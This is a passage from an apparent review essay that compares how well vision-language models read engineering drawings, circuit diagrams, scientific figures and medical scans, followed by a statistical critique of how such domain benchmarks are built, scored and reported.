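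Bai and colleagues tested the models on 42 held-out questions from AECV-Bench and on 40 from ArchCAD, a separate collection of architectural drawings that played no part in the training. These are the average scores from two model judges, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | AECV-Bench, before | AECV-Bench, after | ArchCAD, before | ArchCAD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.417 | 0.699 | 0.327 | 0.589 |
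| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.771 | 0.819 | 0.621 | 0.660 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.738 | 0.811 | 0.521 | 0.693 |

All three models improved on the unfamiliar drawings, and two improved about as much as, or more than, they did on the familiar ones. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence that training on drawings teaches something general.

The judges' scores may overstate the improvement, though, because a quarter of each score is for format and reasoning, which training can improve without making more answers right. The gains are much smaller on a second measure, which looks only at the final answer. Its values on ArchCAD correspond to whole questions out of 41. If so, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 9 right to 15, while the other two gained one question each. Even before this training, the 4-billion-parameter model outscored Qwen3-VL-235B, a far larger model of the same family (0.621 against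 0.538). The smaller model is unlikely to read drawings better, so the judges' scores may partly reflect something else, such as short answers in the expected form. Bai and colleagues describe the study as preliminary.

A better test could use existing material by running MechVL and the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B on the mechanical sheets in LED-BENCH, with and without the images. If MechVL kept most of its 25-point lead with the images and lost it without them, that would be strong evidence that it had learned to read mechanical drawings in general.

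### Symbols that nobody could have taught

Engineering firms often define their own symbols for a project and explain them on a legend sheet, so no training set can cover them in advance. *BlueprintSymVL* (Shteriyanov, Dzhusupova and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models handle such symbols. Each question includes a picture of a symbol, and the model has to find every instance of it on a blueprint. The model gets credit only if both the count and the labels are right.

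The four models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still made errors after being shown the symbol, which suggests that not knowing the symbols wasn't the only cause. They did worse in cluttered areas, confused symbols that looked alike and reported symbols that weren't there. These are failures to see or compare shapes, and they would remain even if a model knew every convention. However, all four models are now old, and seeing a symbol once teaches a model much less than training on thousands of examples.

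Reading the legend seems to be much easier. In *ICICLE*, Shteriyanov, Dzhusupova and Bosch describe a system that guides a vision-language model with marks on the image and matching written instructions. It extracted information from the legend sheets of four industrial projects with 96% to 100% accuracy. A firm could therefore probably use a model to look up what a project's symbols mean, but it would still need a person or a specialised detector to check that the model had found every symbol on the drawing.

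## Whether the pattern holds in medicine, science and electronics

Most of the evidence so far comes from engineering drawings. If models misread drawings because so much of the meaning lies in symbols, they should have similar trouble with circuit diagrams, molecular structures and scientific plots. X-rays and microscope images contain almost no symbols, so a model that struggles only with symbols should read them fairly well. If models misread those images too, the errors would be harder to explain this way.

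### Parts and connections in a circuit

A circuit diagram shows components, such as batteries and resistors, and uses lines for the wires between them. Where two lines cross, a dot usually means the wires join, and no dot means one passes over the other.

A circuit diagram shows a 10-volt battery and three 1,000-ohm resistors. R1 and R2 sit one after the other between the battery's terminals, so they share the voltage and R2 gets 5 volts. R3 has its own path between the terminals. The wire from the positive terminal to R3 crosses the wire between R1 and R2 without a dot, which means the two wires aren't connected. A model that wrongly detects a dot there will still list the parts correctly, but it will calculate that R2 gets the full 10 volts, because a connection at that point would let current bypass R1.

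Each part in a circuit diagram has a familiar shape and usually a printed label, so a model can identify it by looking at one spot, but a connection may run across the page. The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of parts. Four parts with two ends each have eight ends, which make 28 pairs that may or may not be wired together. Twelve such parts make 276 pairs.

Akbari, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *CircuitSense*, tested eight models on this difference. The benchmark has 8,006 problems. In the connection task, the model turns a diagram into a netlist, a text file that lists which component ends meet. These are the scores in percent:

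| Model | Finding components | Recovering connections | Deriving an equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 19.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 88 | 6.3 |
| GLM-4.5V | 100 | 78 | 4.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 95 | 76 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 70 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95 | 68 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90 | 24 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90 | 24 | 3.8 |

Seven of the eight models found components more reliably than connections, much like reading a drawing's labels but not its lines. The component scores are all multiples of 5, so Akbari and colleagues may have scored only a sample of the 200 questions, and small differences between scores mean little.

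Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception, and its trouble came later. The last column covers 5,020 circuits that a program generated, for which the model had to write an equation. For a resistor R followed by a capacitor C, with the output voltage across the capacitor, one such equation is

H(s) = (1/sC) / (R + 1/sC) = 1 / (RCs + 1),

where H is the ratio of output to input voltage and s is a variable related to frequency. The model has to recognise both parts, write down their impedances (how strongly they oppose a changing current), add them, pick out the impedance at the output, divide and simplify. In 100 attempts, Gemini identified the parts correctly 97% of the time but got the output impedance right only 8% of the time. Yet 55% of its final answers were correct. It must often have taken another route, so the 8% probably exaggerates how much that step held it back. Still, the best model of the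 group seems to have failed mostly at algebra, not at seeing the circuit.

Gemini also answered 70% of the same benchmark's textbook problems without being given answer options. Akbari and colleagues think that models recognise textbook problems from their training data and can't do the mathematics for a new circuit. They may be partly right, but many textbook problems ask for a number or a short answer, and deriving a general equation is harder even when the solver knows the circuit.

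This matters for the newest results because they also come from textbooks. *CircuitReason-1k* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 problems from 27 university textbooks and problem collections and gave credit only if a model got every requested quantity right. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.8%, Qwen3.5-122B 84.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.3%. The older Qwen3-VL-235B, with nearly twice as many parameters as Qwen3.5-122B, scored 64.0%. The gap on textbook circuits has therefore narrowed quickly, but it's unclear how much of the gain would carry over to unpublished circuits.

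Yang and colleagues also report that all nine of their models were less accurate on problems with long chains of steps than on problems of medium length (80% against 88% for GPT-5.6 Sol). But four of the nine did better on the long problems than on the shortest ones, so length can't be the only difficulty. Their examples of errors resemble those that models make on drawings. One model reported a current of 1 ampere from an intermediate step, when the correct answer was the 3 amperes in a different branch. Another gave a power of 25 watts instead of 12.5 because it left out a factor of one half that the convention required.

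Circuits from real products are much harder to read. *PCBnet* (2026) tested general models on schematics for printed circuit boards, where they got about 30% of the components right and fewer than 10% of the connections between pins. A specialised system that traces the wires step by step recovered 84.5% of the connections, so the information is evidently in the image, as with Zhang's small network for floor plans. *Circuit-MLLM* (2026) also found that GPT-5.1 often struggled where many wires run close together.

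High scores on textbook circuits can be consistent with low scores on board schematics. Textbook diagrams are small, and questions about them often concern only one part of the circuit, whereas producing a complete netlist requires identifying every connection on a crowded sheet.

### Molecules, crystals and peaks

*Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2024) introduced MaCBench, a benchmark based on how chemists and materials scientists use images. The paper tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B Vision. The table pairs easy and hard tasks on related images and gives the four models' average accuracy.

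| Easier task | Accuracy | Harder task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a hand-drawn molecule to its text formula | 0.80 | Assigning a molecule's arrangement in space | 0.24 |
| Counting the kinds of atom in a crystal | 0.85 | Naming the crystal's symmetry group | 0.45 |
| Naming laboratory equipment | 0.77 | Comparing the hazards of two set-ups | 0.46 |
| Finding the highest peak in an X-ray diffraction pattern | 0.74 | Ranking peaks by height | 0.28 |

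The first row comes closest to a drafting convention. Two molecules can have the same atoms and bonds but differ like a left and a right hand. Chemists draw a bond that points towards the reader as a solid wedge and one that points away as a dashed wedge. The models could match the overall structure, but their scores for the arrangement in space were barely above the 0.22 expected from guessing.

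The last row is weaker evidence than it looks for Alampara and colleagues' view that models have a basic inability to chain steps. Ranking five peaks means picking the highest, then the next highest, and so on, four times in all. If a model gets each pick right 74% of the time, independently, it ranks all five correctly 0.74⁴ = 30% of the time. That is almost exactly the models' score, so errors on individual picks may be enough to explain the drop.

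MaCBench helps show whether text carries the answer, because Alampara and colleagues gave the models the same information as an image and as text. The models did better with text on every such task. Text improved performance by nearly 35% when the models had to find a peak's position in a diffraction pattern, but by only 4 percentage points when the image showed a crystal's dimensions as printed numbers. These models read printed numbers in an image nearly as well as text, but not positions along an axis, which is what Kondratenko and colleagues would expect.

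Tables fit the pattern less well. The models averaged only 0.53 at extracting a material's composition from a table, although this task is mostly reading. It also requires matching each number to its row and column, and the models may have failed at that.

All four models in MaCBench are now at least two years old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. A newer benchmark, ALD/E-ImageMiner, covers atomic layer deposition and etching, techniques that add or remove material one layer of atoms at a time. *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (2026) describes the benchmark as a collection of 1,951 figures of 49 kinds from 205 publications, including spectra, molecular structures, process diagrams and multi-panel composites.

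The four tasks are to classify a figure, extract its data into a table, summarise it and answer questions about it. In the Chinese press, Sina's *一张图里藏着多少科学，AI 能读懂几分？* (2026) gives the example of a figure with five panels. One question is what suggests disorder in a thin film, and the answer depends on comparing the widths of two peaks, 13 degrees and 9 degrees, from scans in different directions. According to the article, the annotators drew a box around every panel because models otherwise often take data from the wrong one, which is the same binding problem as matching a label to its line, but on a larger scale.

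Teams from around the world competed on these tasks in 2026. *ICDAR 2026 Competition on Information Extraction from Atomic Layer Deposition/Etching* (2026) names data extraction and question answering as the tasks with the largest remaining problems. Extracting data takes more than reading text, because the numbers on a curve usually aren't printed. Sina cites earlier research on scatter plots in which models found the axes and legend but left out or invented points where the data were dense.

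The results are similar for phase diagrams, which map the form a material takes at each temperature and composition. *MatPhaseBench* (2026) tested 13 models and found that their descriptions were mostly superficial, with too little grounding in thermodynamics. A line on such a diagram marks a boundary between forms, so a model can describe the line's shape well and still miss how the material changes across it.

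### Charts in research papers

Charts also have conventions, but charts are common on the web, so a model will have been trained on far more of them than phase diagrams or floor plans. CharXiv, a 2024 benchmark, has 2,323 figures from research papers and separates questions that ask for a description of a figure from questions that require reasoning. On the reasoning questions, GPT-4o scored 47.1% and people scored 80.5%, according to *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026).

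The leading models in the comparison by Rasheed and colleagues read documents and charts so well that the 33-point gap has probably closed, though their scores aren't from CharXiv.

Test makers have already moved on to harder charts. *Chartography* (2026) has 100 tasks that experts wrote about charts they use at work, including an engineering design chart from a US government agency. The tasks were screened for difficulty against leading models, so a low score would show that some charts are still hard for models, not that models are generally bad at reading charts.

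Charts are the best evidence for the hopeful view. They also show that these models can handle visual conventions they have seen often enough. But answering one question about a plot is easier than recovering all its data, which may be why extraction proved so hard in the same year's competition on deposition and etching figures.

### X-rays and tissue

Medical images are different. An X-ray may have no text except a letter marking the patient's left or right side. The difficulty is telling disease from the normal variation among healthy bodies.

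*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 difficult cases, each with a single diagnosis that a specialist could make from the image alone. Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees read all the cases, and the researchers tested each model three times in August 2025. An exact diagnosis earned full credit and a partly correct one half. The table gives the average scores in percent.

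| Reader | All 50 cases | CT (24) | MRI (13) | X-ray (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83 | 79 | 98 | 89 |
| Trainees | 45 | 57 | 58 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 22 | 45 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 29 | 35 | 22 |
| OpenAI o3 | 23 | 19 | 33 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | 12 | 8 | 23 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

No model came close to the radiologists, and more reasoning hardly helped GPT-5.

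The trainees' overall score of 45% can't be right if their scores for each type of scan are, because all three are higher. Weighting those three scores by the number of cases gives about 56%. The models' overall scores are consistent with their scores by scan type. The error matters because the next model was compared with the trainees' overall score. In November, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. Both scores are above 45%, but the model and the trainees would be roughly tied if the trainees had scored 56%.

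The best model score nearly doubled in about three months. One case showed an inflamed appendix. GPT-5 couldn't reliably locate it and diagnosed a different bowel disease. Gemini 3 Pro found it, described its swollen shape and changes in the surrounding fat, and ruled out about five conditions that look similar. No symbol marks these features, so the reader has to know where the appendix should be and how wide it normally is.

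The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the follow-up, RadLE 2.0, tested 16 models on 200 cases. Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, had the highest raw accuracy, almost level with the radiologists. It was more accurate than newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which are better at many other things, so accuracy on X-rays and scans evidently doesn't rise with every release.

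The main score also depends on confidence. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists got 988.7 of 2,000 points, and Claude Fable 5, the best model, got 758. Suppose each case is worth 10 points at full confidence. A model that is always fully confident and gets 120 of the 200 cases right scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. If it answered "I don't know" on half of the 80 cases it gets wrong, it would score 800. So a model can trail the radiologists on this score mainly because it is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

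Other radiology results are less consistent. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), GPT-5 diagnosed 30.9% of 679 radiology cases correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 21.5%, the reverse of their order on RadLE. The samples are large enough that this is unlikely to be chance. Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3% on the Japanese board examination for radiologists when given the images, according to *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, a summary of the study by the company OwnYourAI. Newly certified radiologists scored between 65% and 83%. A board exam presumably includes more ordinary cases than RadLE, for which Datta and colleagues chose hard ones.

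Progress hasn't been uniform either. AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* describes a study in which GPT-5 invented at least one finding in 60% of examinations, compared with 46.8% for the much older GPT-4V. On X-rays alone, the rate rose from 19.6% to 26.4%.

Models seem to have progressed on microscope images much as they have on X-rays, improving substantially but with much room left. *MicroVQA* (2025) has 1,042 multiple-choice questions written by biologists, and the best model initially scored 53%. Models built on smaller language models did only slightly worse, which suggests that the difficulty lay in reading the images rather than in reasoning in words. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 68.8% in tests by Asadi and colleagues, though it could answer many of the questions without the image. With tools, Gemini 4 Carbon reliably solved 64% of the biologists' tasks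 in VIALS-AA.

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope. On the two collections in *CaseScope* (2026), published in November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the exact diagnosis in 60.6% and 37.8% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 39.9% and 25.2%. The gap of more than 20 points on the first collection is much wider than one would expect from these two strong models' scores on college exams.

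### Doctors' notes against the film

Medical images contain little text, but in practice they come with the patient's history, which models rely on heavily. *MedBench v5* (2026) compared models on text-based clinical cases and on cases with images. The leading models' scores were high and close together on the text cases. On the image cases, even the best averaged only about 50 points, and the scores were further apart. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap may exist because the image cases were harder.

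*ClinEdge* (2026) offers more direct evidence from 32 cases, mostly about bones, joints and muscles. When the written history was wrong and the image was right, the models followed the history. All of them failed on the same third of the cases, so asking a second company's model would have given little protection. In one control test, the models picked the right option every time, but their reasoning and reading of the image passed only 57% of the time. *ClinEdge* uses deliberately hard cases and warns against treating its failure rates as typical of everyday use. Still, favoring the text over a correct image is the weakness one would expect in models that handle text better than images.

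A model reading a floor plan could make the same mistake and report a door that the specification calls for but the plan doesn't show.

### Rules and trained eyes

Poor symbol reading can't explain the errors on X-rays, so the argument from engineering drawings needs to cover more than symbols. The evidence better fits the broader claim that models do worst where neither printed text nor a familiar object gives the answer. This covers an unmarked wire crossing, a dashed wedge and a faint shadow on a lung, but it explains less because it doesn't identify what the three have in common.

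MaCBench allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of difficulty because it tested the same models on both. In 2024, at least, the models did about equally badly, averaging 0.24 on the arrangement of molecules, where the wedges have a fixed meaning, and 0.24 on images from atomic force microscopes, which show the surface of a material and have few symbols apart from a scale.

The remedies probably differ between circuit diagrams and chest X-rays, though. The rule for a dot at a wire crossing fits in one sentence, and a model given that rule only has to detect the dot. A normal lung's appearance can't be summed up that way, so radiologists learn it from thousands of films, and a better prompt or a legend won't replace that experience. Enlarging the image also helps less when the question is whether a grey patch is normal.

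Training data are also much easier to make for circuits. Akbari and colleagues had a program draw 5,020 circuits and calculate the right equation for each, and it could produce many more. A medical example needs an image from a real patient and an expert who knows what is hard to see in it. *ClinEdge* describes such annotated cases as probably the scarcest and most valuable data for closing these gaps. If so, models may learn to read circuit diagrams reliably long before they can read difficult scans reliably.

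## How far the domain benchmarks can be trusted

Most of the evidence that models misread technical images comes from small tests, each written for one profession. Any score depends heavily on which questions a test includes and how the answers are marked, so these tests may understate what models can do, just as standard tests can overstate it.

A benchmark is valid if its score is good evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of validity, and only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough, because two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, most of them about general abilities, but the newer tests on drawings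 have many of the same weaknesses.

### How much luck a score contains

Gemini 3 Pro's 77.2% on the 92 questions of *DrawingVQA* means 71 right answers. Another 92 questions of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score. The usual estimate of this sampling error starts from the standard error,

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.772 × 0.228 / 92) ≈ 0.044.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 9 points here, so the model's true accuracy on such questions could be anywhere from about 69% to 86%.

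This formula is too optimistic for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests with between 3 and 100 questions, for which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets everything right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if no error were possible. For a single score they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

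(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

On 92 questions, the Wilson interval is 68% to 85%, so the choice of formula hardly matters, but it matters more for subscores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 33.3% on quantity take-off, which is consistent with 4 correct answers out of 12. For that result, the usual formula gives an interval of 7% to 60%, and Wilson's gives 14% to 61%.

The much weaker InternVL3.5-8B got 7 of the same 12 questions right, or 58.3%. This doesn't show that it is better at take-off, because two equally good models would differ by three or more questions about 30% of the time if their errors were unrelated. But luck probably doesn't explain why Gemini scored below the young professionals, whose 83.7% is well above the top of Gemini's interval.

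Several questions about one drawing also give less information than the same number about separate drawings, because a model that misunderstands the drawing may get them all wrong. If each drawing has m questions, and r is the correlation between answers on the same drawing, n questions are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 192 written questions on 21 drawings in AECV-Bench would be equivalent to about 73 independent ones, and the 377 questions on 107 sheets in LED-BENCH to about 250. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for shared sources also fails on small tests, and they recommend a Bayesian model for those.

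Running a test several times removes only some of the chance variation in its score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.2%, 53.8% and 50.0% in its three runs on LED-BENCH. More runs would give a better estimate of its accuracy on those 377 questions, but they wouldn't add any drawings. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on a benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and distinguishes it from "generalized accuracy", the accuracy on all similar questions. Buyers usually want to know the generalized accuracy, which needs a wider interval. For GPT-5.6 Sol that interval would be roughly 5 percentage points either way, before allowing for questions that share a sheet.

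Small samples also make it easy to miss a real difference. *DrawingVQA* tested whether multiple choice made its questions easier by turning 20 of them into open-ended ones. The change in accuracy wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the paper concluded that the format gives no advantage. But if a model had answered five fewer of the 20 questions correctly and gained none, its accuracy would have dropped 25 percentage points, and a sign test would still give p = 0.06. A second check, with 49 questions on seven new drawings, gave p = 0.07. If anything, both results hint at a difference. Reporting the size of each change with a confidence interval would have been more useful.

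### A test built from military repair manuals

*Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on diagrams from ten US military repair manuals. Most are parts diagrams, which show an assembly, often pulled apart, with each part numbered. A table on another page gives each part's name.

In the main task, a model saw one of 494 diagrams and had to list every numbered part with a description, a part number and a quantity. Part recall is the share of the table's item numbers that the model listed. Two other scores compare the model's descriptions with the manual's, one by shared words and the other by meaning. In both, a missing part counts as zero or close to it.

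| Model and prompt | Part recall | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Chat, direct | 0.608 | 0.038 | 0.139 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat, step by step | 0.817 | 0.127 | 0.296 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, direct | 0.814 | 0.150 | 0.319 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, step by step | 0.865 | 0.179 | 0.360 |
| Gemma 4 26B, direct | 0.809 | 0.034 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 4 26B, step by step | 0.813 | 0.058 | 0.231 |
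| Qwen3-VL-32B, direct | 0.865 | 0.092 | 0.279 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, step by step | 0.858 | 0.090 | 0.273 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models can find parts but can't describe them faithfully. Both conclusions are less secure than they appear from the table.

The recall score counts only item numbers and doesn't penalize extra ones. Item numbers normally run in sequence, and half of the diagrams in the full collection have 17 parts or fewer. A program that printed the numbers 1 to 60 every time, regardless of what the diagram showed, would probably get close to full recall. The reported baseline was ordinary text-reading software, which found 1.2% of the parts and is therefore much easier to beat than such a program.

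Other features of the test lower recall. When a manual spreads an assembly over two sheets, the benchmark links both sheets to the same table, so a model may lose credit for parts that appear only on the sheet it wasn't shown. The limit on answer length apparently cut off some long lists. GPT-5.2 also often failed to write a valid list for large diagrams unless prompted to work step by step, so its 21-point gain from the step-by-step prompt comes mostly from better formatting.

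### Shared words and shared meaning

The program scores word overlap as F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's words that are in the manual's description and R is the share of the description's words that are in the model's output.

Suppose a manual lists "HOSE, COOLANT, UPPER" and the model writes "upper radiator hose". A mechanic would fetch the same hose for either. But the program splits the text at spaces and leaves the commas attached, so "hose," doesn't match "hose" and only "upper" matches. P and R are both 1/3, and the score is 0.33. Without the commas it would be 0.67, and the remaining loss would come from "radiator", a reasonable word that the manual doesn't use.

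The other score uses a small language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is near 1 if the two lists, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction. The two descriptions of the hose might score 0.8 (the example and the figure are both invented).

Across the eight rows of the table, similarity of meaning is two to six times as high as word overlap. Kumar and colleagues conclude that word overlap understates the models' ability by that factor and that the paraphrases were correct. Word overlap does understate the models' ability, but the factor means little because the two scales differ and even unrelated part names usually get some similarity. Claude's best result, 0.360, works out to about 0.42 for each part it listed. Correct paraphrases should score much higher, so many of the descriptions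 were probably vague or wrong.

Both scores can also be high when the model names the wrong part. If the model had written "HOSE, COOLANT, LOWER", its word overlap would have been 0.67, twice the score of the correct paraphrase. Its similarity of meaning would also have been high, because it differs from the reference answer by one word. A better measure would be whether a mechanic who read the description would order the right part.

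Another, more basic reason for the low scores is that the parts table isn't in the image, so the model has to name each part from its shape. It can't see that the manual calls one part "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE", where "HE" seems to be a cut-off "hexagon". An experienced mechanic with only the diagram might also score badly, but there are no human scores to compare. The scores of 0.03 to 0.18 therefore mainly measure how well models guess the military's wording, and they are poor evidence that models can't read the diagrams.

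The second task is fairer in this respect. It has 60 questions that an expert wrote about 12 diagrams, and the images include the parts tables. A model judge gave the four models average marks between 2.60 and 3.20 out of 5. Each average has an interval 0.8 to 1.0 points wide, which the researchers acknowledge is too wide to rank the models.

### Models that write, filter and mark

In the review by Bean and colleagues, 31.2% of the benchmarks included questions or other material generated by language models, and 17.1% used models as judges. Both practices are common in tests on engineering drawings because engineers' time is expensive.

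A judge's reliability is measurable. Kumar and colleagues had an expert mark 15 of the answers independently and compared the marks using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. They used a version that gives partial credit for near misses and got 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They treat this as support for their judges, but it is only moderate agreement on a tiny sample.

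To prevent favouritism, Claude marked GPT-5.2's answers and GPT-5.2 marked Claude's. However, one may be a stricter marker than the other. Claude led by 0.20 points with the step-by-step prompt, and if Claude marked 0.20 points more harshly than GPT-5.2, that would be enough to produce the lead.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking automatic marks against human judgement on a representative sample. The check on LED-BENCH did this well, but the human marker worked from the reference answers and so couldn't find errors in them. An engineer who has the drawing and hasn't seen the reference answer should do at least some of these checks.

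Models often help write the reference answers for these benchmarks. GPT-5 proposed many of the written questions and answers in AECV-Bench, and GPT-5.2 later scored near the top. People checked every proposal, but a reviewer who starts from a plausible answer may miss an error they would have avoided by working out the answer themselves. The risk is smaller when the model only copies text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 transcribed the parts tables for Enginuity, and 819 of 830 sampled entries were correct.

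Filtering out questions that models already answer correctly can distort a ranking, even when the answer key has no errors. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, with unrelated errors. If every question the first model gets right is removed, it scores zero on the rest, while the second still scores 80%. Real filters are milder and often use several models, but authors should still name those models and report scores on the full, unfiltered set.

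### Drawings that engineers would dispute

Some reference answers are debatable because the drawing is ambiguous or the benchmark's rules are unusual. In AECV-Bench, for instance, a room labelled "Shower" counts as a toilet but a lavatory doesn't.

If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, even a perfect reader would score only about 95%. These errors matter little when the best model scores 50%, but once models pass 90%, much of the remaining "failure" may be in the answer key. Benchmark developers could have two engineers answer each question separately, then drop or reword the questions on which they disagree. The rate of disagreement is also worth publishing because it shows roughly the highest meaningful score.

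Human scores would reveal many of these problems, but only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included them. *DrawingVQA* is the only large test of drawings that does. Without human scores, a result of 50% on the other tests could mean that a model is half as good as an engineer or that the questions are unreasonable.

A useful human baseline doesn't have to be large. If an engineer answers 90 of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for that engineer's accuracy is about 83% to 94%. Because engineers differ, several should take the test, using the same images and rules as the models. NAAIMES adds that the human baseline must be statistically sound.

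### Public drawings and private interests

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test material. Unlike most of these faults, it makes models look better than they are. The floor plans in AECV-Bench come from two public collections and the internet, and LED-BENCH uses textbooks, public repositories and released project documents. The military manuals are public too, including the tables with the answers. The models' output matched the manuals' wording poorly, which suggests that the models hadn't memorised much of the manuals.

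Using private drawings helps ensure that models haven't seen the test material, but only while the drawings stay private. The material in *DrawingVQA* was new to the models it tested, but the team has since put the dataset online, so a model trained in 2026 may have seen it. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions permanently hidden. A much lower score on the hidden questions than on the public ones would then be a warning sign that a model had seen the public ones in training.

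Commercial interests may matter as well. AECV-Bench has four authors, three of whom work for AECFoundry, and Enginuity has six, three of whom work for Predii. A company that builds AI tools for an industry can benefit from a finding that general models aren't good enough for it. Model developers have the opposite incentive when they choose which scores to announce. Neither incentive is evidence of bias, and people who know the trade are often the only ones able to write good questions. Publishing the raw answers is a good safeguard. Kumar and colleagues published both the answers and their scoring code, so anyone can remove the commas and recalculate the word-overlap scores.

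A neutral body with secret data would deal with both problems. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) sets out such a programme. Outside groups supply unpublished data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST publishes scores with their uncertainty. The first three tasks all use vision-language models to analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page. No task covers engineering drawings yet, and the programme started with results from a single model. NIST's *FAQs* also caution against expecting similar results on new data while the programme has so few datasets.

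### Tests chosen for their difficulty

A test that every model passes can't separate good models from bad ones, so benchmark authors look for questions that models fail. Li and colleagues deliberately chose sheets that allow demanding reasoning. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the score is a poor estimate of how a model would do on an engineer's ordinary questions.

A benchmark that contains only hard questions can understate how well a model would do in an office, by the same arithmetic that lets a standard test with too much reading in it overstate this. Suppose 80% of an office's questions are easy, and a model gets 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. It would score 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86% on the office's questions but 50% on the benchmark. Both figures are correct, but a firm that used the benchmark score to predict its own error rate would expect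 50 errors in every 100 answers instead of 14.

Wider error bars don't fix this, because they account for chance and not for the authors' choices. Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling, which 17.1% of the benchmarks used at least partly. For drawings, a firm could spend a month recording every question its staff ask about a set of plans, then test models on a random sample of those questions. I still expect a team to make a new test harder before publication if it turns out to be easy, although some papers with high scores do get published, such as CivilCADBench.

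Easy marking can bias the choice of questions too. NAAIMES warns that automation leads evaluators to test what a machine can score rather than what they want to know. A count of doors, which has one right answer, is much easier to mark than a judgement about whether two drawings are consistent enough to build from.

### What a usable report would state

Published results often leave out basic details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, results came from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

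Scores on technical images depend on some details that matter less for text, such as the size of the image after shrinking. A report on such images should state:

- **Model and settings.** The exact version, the date, the prompt, the reasoning setting and the output limit, and whether the model could crop images or run code.
- **Images.** Where they came from, whether they were public before the model's training ended, and how large they were when the model received them.
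- **Questions.** How the authors chose them, how many they discarded and why, and which models helped to write or filter them.
- **Uncertainty.** The number of questions, separate drawings and repeat runs, with an interval for every score and subscore that the authors interpret.
- **Separate skills.** Scores for reading text, recognising symbols, binding values to objects and combining views, since an average can hide a serious weakness in any of them.
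- **Marking.** The rule for units, tolerances and partly correct answers, and how often the marks agreed with those of an engineer who had the drawing.
- **Points of comparison.** The score for random guessing, the no-image baseline, and the scores of people with a stated level of experience under the same rules.
- **Interests and raw data.** Who paid for the test, what the authors' employers sell, and where others can get the models' answers and mark them again.
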